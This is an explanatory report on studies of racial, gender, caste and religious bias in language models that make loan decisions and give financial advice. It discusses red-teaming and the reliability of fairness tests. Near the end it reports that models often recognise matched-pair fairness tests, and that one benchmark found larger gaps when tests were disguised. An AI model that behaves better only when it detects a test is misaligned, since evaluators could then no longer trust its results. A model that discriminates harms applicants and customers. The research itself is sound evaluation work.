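*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* reports a July 2024 test of five open models, using the 197 simulated borrowers described earlier. The test is especially useful because it varied how much borrower information the model received. The short prompt gave only a credit score and a racial cue. The full prompt added income, loan amount, and the ratios of debt to income and loan to home value. In each prompt, the racial cue was either a stated race or the name of a university, Howard or Brigham Young.

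The table shows the average extra interest, in basis points, that each model charged the Black version of a borrower. A negative figure means the model charged the Black version less.

| Model | Short prompt, stated race | Short prompt, university | Full prompt, stated race | Full prompt, university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 42 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 1 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 27 | 14 | 1 |
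| Command R | −97 | −13 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 24 | 16 | 12 |

With the full prompt, every average disadvantaged Black borrowers. The paper cites a study of real mortgages that found a gap of 6.5 basis points after similar adjustments. The gap was larger than that for four of the five models when the prompt stated race, and for three when it named a university. The comparison is rough because the simulated borrowers differ from the people in the mortgage study.

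The averages also conceal differences in both directions. With the full prompt and stated race, changing the race altered the suggested rate for between 17% and 42% of the borrowers, depending on the model. (The paper's later tables give somewhat different counts, so these shares are approximate.)

In another experiment, the researchers told Mistral 7B the race of the loan officer it was playing. Using the short prompt with stated race, the model charged Black borrowers 31 basis points more when playing a White officer and 37 less when playing a Black officer. With the full prompt, it charged them 14 more as a White officer and 7 more as a Black officer. Few lenders would describe the officer's race in a prompt, but the experiment shows that a word about someone other than the applicant can reverse a gap.

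### Neighborhoods and denial reasons

The newest of the four studies, by Agarwal and colleagues, was published in November 2026 and used the mortgage prompt that opened the first section. They ran 8,373 matched pairs of prompts from California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas through four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The prompts never mentioned the applicant's race. Within each pair, only the neighborhood's minority share and relative income differed. The income difference was slight but could account for a little of any gap in the results.

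The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian neighborhoods with White ones in each state, making 15 comparisons per model. Llama 3.1 8B denied the minority-neighborhood version significantly more often in all 15, by an average of 12.0 points. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where changing the neighborhood raised the denial rate from 34.0% to 54.7%. The average gap was 8.8 points for Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of the same model given further training on financial material, and 4.1 points for Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral 7B's average gap was only 0.6 points, and its gaps were significant only for Black neighborhoods in Georgia and Illinois.

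These averages probably overstate what a lender would see across all its applicants, because the study used only applications that real lenders had refused, few of which were clear approvals.

#### More reasons for the same refusal

Mistral 7B would pass most tests of approval rates, but it gave more reasons for refusing applications from minority neighborhoods. The difference was largest for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York. When the model denied both versions of an application there, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the original and 2.56 for the version with a White neighborhood. It cited "other" in 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the White-neighborhood versions. These figures rest on no more than 78 pairs, because the model denied only about a fifth of the 373 applications. But Mistral gave significantly more reasons for minority neighborhoods in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and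 cited the uninformative "other" more often in 11.

#### Reasons without evidence

In pairs where the finance-tuned model denied both versions, it cited credit history in 52.6% of denials for Black neighborhoods in Georgia and 45.9% for the matched White neighborhoods. The prompt contained no credit history, so both figures should have been zero. The model also cited "insufficient cash" in 35.3% of denials for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York and 18.0% for the White ones, again without any evidence in the prompt.

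The original Llama 3.1 8B had no significant gap for either reason under the same prompt. This suggests that the financial training created or strengthened a link between minority neighborhoods and poor credit, even though the tuned model's gap in denials was smaller. This is only one tuned model, so other financial training might have a different effect. A lender should not assume that a model sold for financial use is fairer than a general one.

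In New York, the original Llama cited collateral in 39.7% of denials for Hispanic neighborhoods and 25.4% of denials for White neighborhoods, although the loan-to-value ratio was the same in both.

Agarwal and colleagues found little sign that the models had simply learned lenders' habits. The models' reasons overlapped poorly with those the real lenders had recorded, with an average similarity between 0.21 and 0.40 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Most of the reasons the models added for minority neighborhoods were ones the lender had not given. Research that the paper cites also found that real lenders give collateral as a reason less often for applicants of color than for comparable White applicants, the opposite of what the models did. Like the models, however, lenders use "other" more often for applicants of color.

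### Equal approvals with Black and White names

By contrast, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, published in May 2026, found little difference between applicants with White and Black names. It used 1,500 pairs of applications that were identical except for the applicant's name, and each application gave a credit score range. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, approved 27.27% of the applicants with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The two applications received different answers in 22 pairs, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap from about 0.5 percentage points in favor of Black names to 0.7 in favor of White names. For these applications, the result rules out all but a very small gap.

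The applications may have been too easy to decide, because the researchers combined incomes, loan amounts and credit scores largely at random, which must have produced many hopeless cases. But they also compared how strongly the model leaned towards "approve" over "deny", and found practically no difference between the two groups. They report equal treatment in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B as well, although they could make Gemma discriminate by altering its internal workings or rewriting the prompt.

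### Why the results differ

The four studies differ in so many ways that comparing their headline figures is of little use. Fortunately, three of them tested Llama 3.1 8B:

| Study | Racial cue | Financial details in the prompt | Result for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Minority share of the neighborhood | Income, debts, loan and home value, but no credit score | Denials 12.0 points higher |
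| *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, short prompt | Stated race | Credit score only | Rates 59 basis points higher |
| *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, full prompt | Stated race | Credit score, income, debts, loan and home value | Rates 5 basis points higher |
| *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* | Name | Credit score, income, loan and home value | No gap in approvals |

The same model can look badly biased or almost fair, depending on the test. The difference between the results of the neighborhood study and the name study therefore cannot be attributed to newer models being fairer.

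#### The kind of cue

The strength of the racial cue affects the size of the gaps. Bowen and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the same 1,000 loans with names in place of a stated race. They used only names that more than 80% of people in an earlier survey had recognized as Black or White. The approval gap fell from 8.5 points to 1.3, and the gap in interest rates fell from 35 basis points to 10. When they used cities instead, the approval gap was an insignificant 0.3 points and the gap in interest rates was 6 basis points.

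The city cue that Bowen and colleagues used was bound to be weak. They compared the cities with the largest and smallest Black population shares in each state, but in twelve states the two shares were less than 5 percentage points apart. The cue also depended on whether the model had learned each city's racial makeup. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this second problem by writing the minority share into the prompt as a number, which made their cue almost as explicit as a stated race. This may be why they found large gaps by neighborhood when Bowen and colleagues found hardly any by city.

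Results also varied by model, so the choice of cue does not fully explain the differences. Gemma 3 showed no gap when names were the cue, and its confidence interval excludes a gap as large as GPT-4 Turbo's 1.3 points. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B also reacted very differently to the same neighborhood figures.

#### Missing credit scores

The results from the short and full prompts support Agarwal and colleagues' suspicion that the missing credit scores made their models rely more on the neighborhood. When the prompt stated race, adding financial details reduced the average absolute difference in rates in four of the five models. In Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest gap in the neighborhood study, the difference fell from 59 basis points to about 6, so a good part of that gap may come from incomplete files.

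But Llama 3.1 70B's gap widened from 13 basis points to 32. GPT-4 Turbo, which had a credit score for every applicant, still showed an 8.5-point gap in approvals. Fuller information seems to reduce bias in many models without eliminating it. A direct test would rerun the neighborhood pairs with credit scores added, which Agarwal and colleagues suggest as future work.

If a model relies on race when it lacks better information, its bias may be worst for people with thin credit files, such as those who have borrowed little. A test that uses only complete applications would miss this.

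#### Age and size

Newer and larger models were not reliably fairer. The approval gap fell from 31.9 points to 8.3 between the 2023 and 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but rose from almost zero to 8.5 between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3 Opus, the larger and more capable of the two Claude models, had a much larger approval gap than the other. Llama 3 70B recommended more extra interest for Black applicants than Llama 3 8B did.

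In the Llama 3.1 family, the larger model was fairer than the smaller one with the short prompt but less fair with the full prompt. Because any advantage of size depends on the prompt, a lender that upgrades to a larger model needs to test the new model for fairness.

#### Prompt format and choice of cases

Format is the explanation with the least evidence. Agarwal and colleagues used one generic chat layout for every model, and their prompts asked for reasons as well as a decision. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* forced the model to answer with a single letter. These choices could affect a model's behavior, but none of the four studies varied only the format. Asking for reasons probably didn't change the decisions much, because the models had to write the decision first, but the list of possible reasons in the prompt may have made denial more likely. Running the neighborhood pairs in each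 model's own chat layout would be an easy way to test whether the layout matters.

The choice of applications to test probably matters more, because bias mainly changes decisions on borderline ones. Many of the refused applications in the neighborhood study were presumably borderline, while the name study combined incomes and loan amounts at random.

The strength of the cue and the missing financial details are the explanations with the best support. They suggest that a lender should expect biased recommendations from a system that gives the model a direct indicator of race and incomplete information about the applicant's finances.

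### The leading models of late 2026

None of the four studies tested a leading commercial model from late 2026. The newest model they used as an underwriter was Gemma 3, from 2025. Even Agarwal and colleagues, who published in November 2026, used small open models from earlier generations and acknowledge that lenders are more likely to choose larger or commercial systems.

It is unclear whether anyone has published a matched-pair lending test of the latest models. Developers may report bias results in system cards, the documents they release about a new model's abilities and risks, but a good score on general stereotype questions would not show whether a model is biased in lending. Results from older models can't be assumed to apply either, because the size and even the direction of the bias changed from one model to the next. A lender considering a current model would have to test it on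 the kinds of applications the lender receives, including incomplete ones.

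## What tests of financial advice have found

The share of savings that chatbots recommend investing in stocks is usually one or two percentage points lower for women than for men. This gap is too small for a customer to notice in a single answer, but it adds up over a working life. It is harder to judge than a gap in loan approvals because men and women ask for different things, and some of the difference in advice may be what they wanted.

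### A lifetime of following the advice

Most tests of financial advice use invented customers, but Choukhmane and colleagues used messages from real people, so their study is the best evidence on the advice customers actually get. Each respondent wrote three messages: a description of their finances, a question about how much to spend over the coming year and a question about how to invest. Together, the three messages averaged just under 100 words.

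The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who started work at 22 with no savings, retired at 65 and died by 90. For each year of each life, they drew a message from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status. They used GPT-5.2's reply to set the simulated person's spending and saving, as in the earlier example of the 26-year-old saver, and drew random pay changes, job losses and investment returns before moving to the next year.

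The advice would improve most people's choices, judged by standard economic theory. Life cycle theory holds that people should build up a reserve, save for retirement while working, and keep a smaller share of their savings in stocks later in life. Respondents held about 30% of their savings in stocks on average, and a third owned none. Nearly all the simulated people owned stocks, which made up about 65% of their savings on average and were mostly in diversified funds. In every age group, more than a fifth of respondents had less than $10,000 saved, while virtually everyone in the simulation had more than that by age 30.

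These results assume that people follow the advice every year for decades. When the researchers applied it once to the respondents' real finances, it raised the share in stocks by only about 5 percentage points. Some of the advice was poor. After a job loss, GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by roughly half, about as much as income had fallen, even when the person had plenty of savings. The overall pattern was similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra.

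To compare groups, Choukhmane and colleagues reran the simulation with messages from one group at a time. Pay, job losses and market returns were the same in every run, so any difference in wealth came from the messages and the model's replies to them.

| Messages written by | Wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 lower (4.1%) | 2.9 points less in stocks |
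| People who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong, compared with those who got all five right | $46,000 lower (4.1%) | 1.6 points less in stocks |
| People who had not recently used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 lower (5.7%) | 4.3% less saved |

(The percentages appear to come from the logarithm of wealth, which gives the richest people less weight, so they don't line up exactly with the dollar amounts.)

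The gender gap is much smaller than the potential benefit of the advice. Following the advice every year raised the share held in stocks by up to 40 percentage points compared with what respondents of the same age actually held. A woman who followed it could therefore end up much better off than if she hadn't, but still about 4% behind a man.

### What people ask and what the model supplies

The wealth gap alone doesn't show that GPT-5.2 treated women differently, because men and women wrote about different things. Stanford GSB reports that the women's wording led to advice that emphasized safer assets and a reserve for household expenses.

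In the label experiment mentioned earlier, which separates the two causes, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Some women's messages therefore reached the model labeled as a man's, and the reverse. The researchers then fitted the regression

Y = β_D × (woman wrote it) + β_S × (labeled as a woman) + δ + ε,

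where Y is the recommended change in the percentage of savings held in diversified stock funds in one year. The term δ allows for differences in age, income and employment, and ε is what the formula leaves unexplained. β_D measures the effect of what women write, whichever label the message carries. They call this demand. β_S measures the effect of the label on otherwise identical messages, which they call supply.

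They later did the same with race labels. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Comparison | Who wrote the message | Label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −0.96 | −0.54 | −1.50 |
| Black and White | +0.66 | +0.03 | +0.69 |
| Asian and White | −0.65 | −0.16 | −0.81 |

For gender, 0.96 of the 1.50 points come from the messages, the two-thirds share given earlier. Both estimates have standard errors of 0.15, so the label's share could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. The estimates are also for one year's investment advice, so they don't show that the label costs women a third of the $60,000.

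Results differed for other kinds of advice. Women's messages led to slightly smaller holdings of individual stocks, cryptocurrency and similar assets, and the label had no effect on these holdings. The amount the model recommended saving did not differ significantly by gender, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference of several percentage points.

A single customer could not detect the label's effect. When the researchers sent the same message five times, the recommended share in stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, twelve times the label's effect. Random variation tends to cancel out over the years, but the label's average effect is always in the same direction.

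#### No effect from race labels

Labeling a message as coming from a Black person changed the recommended investment in stock funds by only 0.03 points, with an uncertainty range of about −0.3 to +0.4. That range rules out an effect as large as the one for women. The estimate for Asian customers is also close to zero, but its range barely excludes an effect that large.

This is encouraging after the large gaps found in some loan tests that stated the applicant's race, but those tests used older models and a different task. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that developers may train models more strictly against unequal treatment by race than by gender. They also warn that "I am Black" is the kind of statement such training would teach a model to handle carefully. A name or a dialect might have a different effect, as it did in the tests by Tonneau and colleagues described earlier. The survey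 had no data on Hispanic ethnicity, so the study's results don't cover Hispanic customers.

### Changing one word across 33 models

Researchers had found signs of a gender gap in older models. In *Implicit bias in LLMs*, Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024) sent GPT-4 2,400 requests for financial advice that mentioned the customer's stereotypically male or female profession but not their gender. The model gave less risky advice to people in the stereotypically female professions. Profession is a realistic cue, but professions also differ in pay and job security, which are good reasons to give different advice.

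Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, gave 33 widely used models from five companies prompts that were identical except for the word "man" or "woman". On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into stock funds than men. The gap persisted across companies, model generations and levels of complexity, so a newer or more complex model cannot be assumed to be free of it.

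The effect on one person's wealth is modest, but every woman who asks for advice could face it. If stocks return 4 percentage points a year more than safer investments, holding 1.8 points less in stocks would reduce the yearly return by about 0.07 points. A lump sum invested for 40 years would end up nearly 3% smaller.

The 1.8-point gap is about three times the effect of the label in the study by Choukhmane and colleagues, though the comparison is rough because the two studies measured somewhat different things. The gap may be larger because real customers' messages give a model more to respond to than a researcher's short description does. This would fit Foltyn and Olsson's finding that richer information about the investor narrowed the gap but did not close it.

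### Gender and caste in India

The largest reported gender gap is a 60.1% difference in initial resources, from Mahajan's benchmark of 31,734 GPT-4o answers. GPT-4o was not told what the customers owned, so it had to guess their wealth, monthly income and savings from details such as age and education. Mahajan added the three guesses together, so the gap is in the model's assumptions about customers, not in its advice. GPT-4o would have much less to guess if customers stated their savings and income.

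The gap also comes from a small part of the benchmark. The main gender comparison has 702 matched pairs, about 4% of all the answers. Another 11,655 pairs also named one of 777 districts, and 3,510 varied caste.

#### Does naming a district shrink the gap?

Mahajan reports that naming the customer's district cut the gap in initial resources from 60.1% to 2.5%, and suggests that the model relies more on gender when it has no information about location. If that were true, adding a place name would be a very cheap remedy. But the prompts differed in another important way. Those without a district covered 13 ages from 18 to 70, while every customer in the district prompts was 25. (Mahajan's text says that the caste prompts were the ones with a fixed age, but the data tables show that it was the district prompts.)

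Results for each age show what happens when the ages match:

| Prompts | Men's initial resources compared with women's | Men's resources after the advice compared with women's |
|---|---|---|
| No district, all ages | +60.1% | +46.8% |
| No district, age 25 | −3.6% | +3.6% |
| District named, age 25 | +2.5% | +7.9% |

At 25 there was hardly any gap. If anything, it was slightly larger in the prompts that named a district, although the figures for prompts without a district come from only 54 pairs and could be due to chance. The district prompts also left out customers with PhDs and did not specify whether the customer lived in a city or the countryside. The benchmark therefore provides no good evidence that naming a district reduces gender bias.

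Most of the average gap between men and women comes from older customers. GPT-4o assumed that 70-year-old men had 54% more wealth than women of the same age, and this age alone accounts for over a quarter of the average gap in rupees. The caste prompts show the same pattern, with almost no gap at 25 and an 87% gap at 70. These assumptions about men and women may reflect real differences in wealth among older Indians. Even so, an adviser should ask an older woman what she owns instead of assuming that she owns little.

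#### Different expectations and different products

The district prompts give better evidence about the advice itself, because men and women started with nearly equal resources. By GPT-4o's estimates, its advice would raise a woman's monthly income by about 7,300 rupees and a man's by about 9,800. Risky assets such as stocks appeared in 43% of its answers to men and 34% of those to women.

The suggestions sometimes differed sharply. In one pair, the model advised the man to start a small monthly investment in a mutual fund and the woman to consider a bank deposit or a post office savings scheme. In another, it suggested work in retail or hospitality to the man and training in tailoring, beauty services or handicrafts to the woman. Mahajan selected the examples, though, and not all of them fit the pattern. In one, the model advised the man to open a deposit account, while its advice to the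 woman included a mutual fund.

A second language model compared the replies and judged the advice biased in about 96% of pairs in the main gender comparison. This rate is so high that the model may have labeled almost any difference as bias.

The caste gap described earlier remained after Mahajan adjusted for gender, education and other details. Estimated resources after the advice were 114,000 rupees lower for the Scheduled Castes than for the General category. The difference was almost the same for the Scheduled Tribes, another disadvantaged group, and was 72,600 rupees for the Other Backward Classes, an official category for other disadvantaged castes.

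Caste also affected which products GPT-4o mentioned. It mentioned government schemes in 71% of its answers to Scheduled Caste customers and 34% of its answers to General category customers. This could help, since India has schemes for disadvantaged castes that some customers may not know about. It would be harmful if the schemes replaced advice on investing, but 97% of the answers to Scheduled Caste customers also mentioned investments or deposits, compared with 99% for the General category. GPT-4o also mentioned insurance less often to Scheduled Caste customers (23% compared with 29%), which is harder to justify.

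### Religious language in advice

Advice can also differ in its wording. In *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), Khan, Umer and colleagues asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to write short emails from a financial adviser to a client about global stocks, buying a house or life insurance. The prompts described each person as Christian, Muslim or Hindu, or gave no religion. Three researchers each ran all the prompts around May and June 2025, producing 432 emails in total.

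The researchers classed only 15% of ChatGPT's emails, 13% of Gemini's and 18% of Grok's as free of religious bias. They counted any religious language as bias, including scripture quotations and words such as "halal" and "stewardship". They did not study whether the advice itself changed.

These figures overstate the problem. A prompt that asks for an email from a Muslim adviser to a Muslim client, and gives no other details about them, makes a reference to Islam likely. When the prompt gave no religion for either person, none of the emails contained religious language.

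The emails to clients with no stated religion are more worrying, because the models brought the adviser's religion into the advice in 21 of 27 combinations of religion, topic and model. A bank that described its adviser's background in a prompt could unintentionally send religious messages to customers who had never mentioned religion. The researchers also found that the emails were more deferential to Hindu and Muslim clients, with phrases like "you may wish to consider", and more direct with Christian ones. This finding is weaker because it relies on interpretation of tone, partly by ChatGPT.

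Religion can matter to financial advice, since many Muslims avoid products that pay or charge interest. But a Muslim customer may not want religious investments, and a chatbot can find out by asking.

### How human advisers compare

Human advisers also treat men and women differently, and some of the gaps are much larger. In *Gender Differences in Pension Investment*, Curi, Dibiasi and colleagues (2026) gave advisers at four Italian pension funds client descriptions that differed only in gender. The advisers were 22 percentage points less likely to recommend a stock-oriented portfolio to women than to men, but they recommended the same contributions for both. GPT-5.2 also recommended that women put less in stocks, with no clear difference in recommended saving.

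The 22 points measure how often advisers chose a type of portfolio, so they aren't directly comparable with the 1.8 points that Foltyn and Olsson found. But even if the stock-oriented portfolio held only 20 points more in stocks than the alternative, the advisers' choices would leave women with 4.4 points less in stocks on average, more than twice the gap from the language models.

Human advisers may also have a financial interest in their recommendations. *Gender Differences in Financial Advice* (Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues, 2025) studied about 27,000 meetings at a large German bank. Advisers were more likely to recommend the bank's expensive in-house funds to women and to give men a rebate on sales fees. The financial incentive is weaker for a general chatbot that earns no commission, although that could change if its developer started to profit from the products it names.

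Human advisers can give women riskier advice than they give men. Bhattacharya and colleagues sent undercover clients to financial advisers in Hong Kong, according to the investment firm Alpha Architect's summary of their 2024 study. The advisers told women more often than men to buy individual or local securities, which are riskier than a diversified fund. Even women who seemed confident about investing got different advice than men did.

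Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) gave human advisers and language models the same cases and found that the human advisers' recommendations to clients strongly reflected their own portfolios. The effect was weaker among older and more experienced advisers.

Together, these studies suggest that a woman who switches from a human adviser to a chatbot may face less gender bias in how much she is told to invest in stocks. But the evidence comes from different countries and kinds of advice, so it does not establish that chatbots are fairer in general. Many chatbot users would also not have paid for a human adviser.

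### Personalization or stereotyping?

The disagreement over these results is whether a model should use gender to guess what a customer wants. Choukhmane and colleagues point out that the model may be treating gender as a sign of other things, such as willingness to take risks or the chance of losing a job. If women are on average less willing to take risks, slightly safer advice would suit more of them. On this view, a model that ignored gender would discard useful information.

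Gender is a poor guide to what any one person wants. Suppose 60% of women and 45% of men prefer cautious investments, and a chatbot serves equal numbers of each. If it gives everyone cautious advice, the advice will be wrong for 47.5% of customers. If it gives cautious advice to women and bolder advice to men, it will still be wrong for 42.5%. Asking each customer how much risk they want to take would prevent most of these mistakes and would fit the suitability duties of regulated advisers.

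Real differences between men and women don't always support giving women safer advice. Women live longer on average, for example, which could be a reason for a young woman to hold more in stocks.

Giving an adviser more information about the customer is one way to test the personalization argument. If gender only stood in for missing information, its effect should then disappear. In Foltyn and Olsson's tests, richer information reduced the gap, so part of it probably came from using gender as a substitute for missing details. The remaining gap could reflect details that were still missing, but stereotyping is at least as good an explanation.

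The evidence on human advisers points more clearly to stereotyping. The gap that Curi and colleagues found persisted after they accounted for advisers' beliefs about clients' willingness to take risks. *Unintended Discrimination in Financial Advice*, by Eyting, Hett and colleagues, found that advisers relied too much on group stereotypes and too little on the individual client's preferences.

The German data suggest that advisers used gender as a proxy for financial knowledge. An earlier version of *Gender Differences in Financial Advice* reports that women with more financial ability rejected the recommendations more often, but men with more financial ability did not. One would expect this if advisers had based their offers to women on a stereotype that women know little about finance. The stereotype may have been right on average, but advisers used it to sell more expensive products rather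 than to personalize their advice.

The effect of the gender label on GPT-5.2 is therefore difficult to defend, because customers usually write something about their goals and the model can ask about anything they leave out. It is more reasonable for the advice to vary with the messages themselves. If a woman writes that she wants to keep her money safe, a lower share in stocks is what she asked for, and overriding her wishes to equalize the averages for men and women would be worse advice.

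The messages also include details that don't express a preference. Someone who mentions groceries and a loan has not said anything about risk, and a model that responds with safer investments may be reacting to vocabulary it associates with cautious people. Stanford GSB notes that people who know less about finance wrote messages that gave less information about their finances and led to less personalized advice, so a fuller prompt might help them most.

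The experiment by Choukhmane and colleagues can't separate the effect of what customers want from the effect of how they word it, because each message contains both. A researcher could test this by rewriting every message in the same plain style, keeping the goals, debts and stated attitude to risk, and checking how much of the gender gap remained. Without such a test, two-thirds is best read as an upper limit on the share of the gap that comes from what customers want.

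## Why a passed test may not hold in real use

A model that passes a matched-pair test has treated the pairs equally with a particular prompt, set of cases, output format and scoring method. A lender or customer may use it under different conditions. A person may also read the model's output before making a decision, and unequal treatment may appear only in that decision.

Zollo and colleagues demonstrated four versions of this problem in December 2024. The models they tested are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments exactly. Later researchers have studied the same problems in newer models, with mixed results.

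### Equal quality, unequal selection

The experiment most relevant to lenders involved hiring. Researchers had GPT-4o write 250 résumés without names for a social worker in New York. They made four versions of each, with names typical of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants, and had five small models summarize all 1,000. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording a new summary repeats. No model's average score differed by more than 0.02 between groups. Llama 2 7B scored highest, so a developer could have chosen it as both the best model and a fair one.

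A larger model, Llama 3 70B, then rated each summary from 1 to 10, acting as the hiring manager. Applicants rated 9 or 10 got an interview. With Llama 2 7B's summaries, White applicants got interviews about 5 percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic applicants with the same résumés. With summaries from another model, Gemma 2 2B, the largest gap was under 2 percentage points.

To check whether the manager was reacting to the names, the researchers had Llama 2 7B summarize the résumés without names and added the names afterward. The largest gap fell from 5.2 points to 2, so most of the gap seems to have come from the summaries. In one pair, written by a third model, the summary for "John Harris" was over a third longer than the one for "Diego Hernandez" and called him "compassionate". Only Harris got an interview, although the Hernandez summary had the higher ROUGE score.

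The evidence for this gap is weak. A difference of 5.2 points is 13 applicants out of 250, and both the summaries and the ratings involved randomness. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found significant demographic bias in models' decisions but very little in their summaries. It is much clearer that the quality score, ROUGE, is weak, because it counts shared words and a summary can lose its most persuasive phrases without scoring lower.

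Summarizing documents is also one of the more likely uses of language models in lending. A lender that uses a model to summarize loan files should test what underwriters decide after reading the summaries. If it can't, it can compare the summaries' length, tone and choice of facts across matched pairs.

### Results that depend on the test questions

Red teaming means trying to provoke bad behavior from a model. Developers often have another model write the provocative questions, because human testers are expensive. Zollo and colleagues had seven models each write 1,000 hostile questions with a blank for the name of a group, filled the blank with "women", and put the questions to four chatbots. A separate program scored the answers for toxicity.

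Across all seven sets of questions, Llama 3 8B was clearly the worst of the four chatbots. With the questions written by Mistral 7B, it looked like the best. A developer who happened to pick Mistral 7B, a perfectly reasonable choice, would have drawn the wrong conclusion. (The prompt also told the chatbots that they could be negative, so the scores say little about how often they would insult anyone in ordinary use.)

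Later work found the same instability in tests with no hostile questions. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used methods rank the same models differently. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on standard multiple-choice questions about bias in 22 formats, running each format five times. The formats differed only in how they presented the choices and in whether the model answered before or after explaining itself.

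For a typical model and topic on BBQ, the set of stereotype questions described earlier, the format accounted for 55 to 61% of the variation in the bias score, compared with about 19% expected by chance with this design. The remaining variation came from repeated runs, so the result shows that format matters more than randomness, but it doesn't show that format matters more than the choice of model. The models' ranking also changed with the format, and in some categories the same model could rank near the top or near the bottom.

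The most striking change was in one model's score for bias about physical appearance, which changed 57-fold between formats. That ratio is large because the score started close to zero, going from −0.002 to 0.122 on a scale from −1 to 1. The same model's score for age bias is more informative. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.20 on questions whose text left the answer open.

### Single questions and conversations

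Most tests score a model's answer to a single question, while a customer planning for retirement may exchange a dozen messages with a chatbot. Zollo and colleagues tested whether earlier messages matter by placing up to five exchanges about school mathematics or health before each hostile question about gay people. Gemma 2 2B gave more toxic answers than the larger Gemma 2 9B without the earlier exchanges, but the larger model was consistently worse with them.

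Gemma 2 9B had written the chatbot's side of every earlier exchange, which complicates the comparison because it was continuing its own conversation while the other model was continuing Gemma's. The earlier exchanges were also unrelated to the final question, which is unusual in real conversations.

*DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) used more natural conversations. GPT-4o mini played a user interested in a stereotype, such as the idea that women are emotional, and wrote each new question in response to the previous answer. The simulated user could not state negative stereotypes outright. The study tested six models on 240 stereotypes. Gemma 3 12B gave a biased answer 3.3% of the time when asked about each stereotype directly in a single question. In five-question conversations, it gave at least one biased answer 16 to 24% of the time, depending on the simulated user's instructions.

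Much of that increase may come simply from asking more questions. If each answer had an independent 3.3% chance of being biased, five answers would include at least one biased answer

1 − (1 − 0.033)⁵ ≈ 15.6%

of the time, which is close to the lower figure. For Qwen3 8B, the same calculation predicts about 50%, and the real figure was 15 to 22%. Hida and colleagues also found no steady rise in bias from one answer to the next. Their results therefore don't establish that long conversations make models more prejudiced.

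For a customer, though, the number of biased answers may matter more than the rate. When the researchers extended the conversations to ten questions, another 8 to 11% of conversations, depending on the model, had their first biased answer after the fifth question. A test of an advice chatbot should use conversations about as long as real ones and measure both the share of answers that are biased and the share of customers who receive at least one biased answer.

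### Changed settings

The last of the 2024 experiments tested Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator. Users can adjust its guidance scale, and lower values give more novel pictures. The researchers generated 128 images of women from each of four ethnic groups at various values and used a program to score them for sexual content. The groups had similar scores at a value of 3, but images of Latina women scored far higher than the others from 7 upward. A developer who tested only at 3 would have missed this difference.

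Text generators have similar settings. In *Beyond Model Weights*, Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They tested three models with 24 combinations of settings, such as how many words to fill in at once. Each model's bias score changed by more than 40% between combinations, and the ranking of the models changed too. Extra training reduced bias on average but did not reliably stop it from varying with the settings. Some of the fastest settings also produced many unreadable answers, which makes the bias scores for those settings less reliable.

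For ordinary language models, the main setting is temperature, and the evidence is less clear. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tested models on court cases, found fewer statistically significant biases at higher temperatures and suggests that the extra randomness may hide bias without removing it. *DIF* (2025) found that changing the temperature added noise to bias scores, with no clear pattern across models. A lender should therefore test at the temperature it will use. Testing at a high temperature to imitate varied conditions will take more cases to find the same gap.

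### When the model recognizes a test

A model might also behave better because it can recognize a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier requests in a separate session and asked what each had been for. The models called a request a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time when it had contained identical applications under different names. They volunteered this explanation only 2% of the time when the applications differed in quality, as real ones do.

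It is less clear whether models show less bias when they recognize a test. Vohra and Ravikiran report that *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models allocate charitable aid, found gaps several times larger when the requests were disguised. It also found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some groups when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage with five models from 2026, and found no reliable difference by name in any format. Their lending result is firmer for ratings than for rankings, where they could have missed a small penalty.

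Disguising a test is still sensible because it takes little effort. A tester can send each application separately, mix matched pairs in with ordinary files, and leave out any mention of fairness that isn't in the prompt used in practice.

### How choosing among tests misleads

Since results vary so much with the method, a developer who runs several tests will often find one that the model passes. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) named this practice in *D-Hacking* and compared it to searching through data until something looks statistically significant.

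They demonstrated it with mortgage data from Boston and four kinds of conventional prediction model, all trained to approve men and women at similar rates. They randomly divided the data into training and test cases ten times. Logistic regression, a simple scoring formula, had the largest average gap in approval rates between men and women, at 20.1 percentage points. The other three models averaged between 9.0 and 10.6 points. On one of the ten divisions, however, logistic regression had the smallest gap of the four, at 6.7 points. A developer who used only that division would have chosen logistic regression as the fairest model, despite its large average gap.

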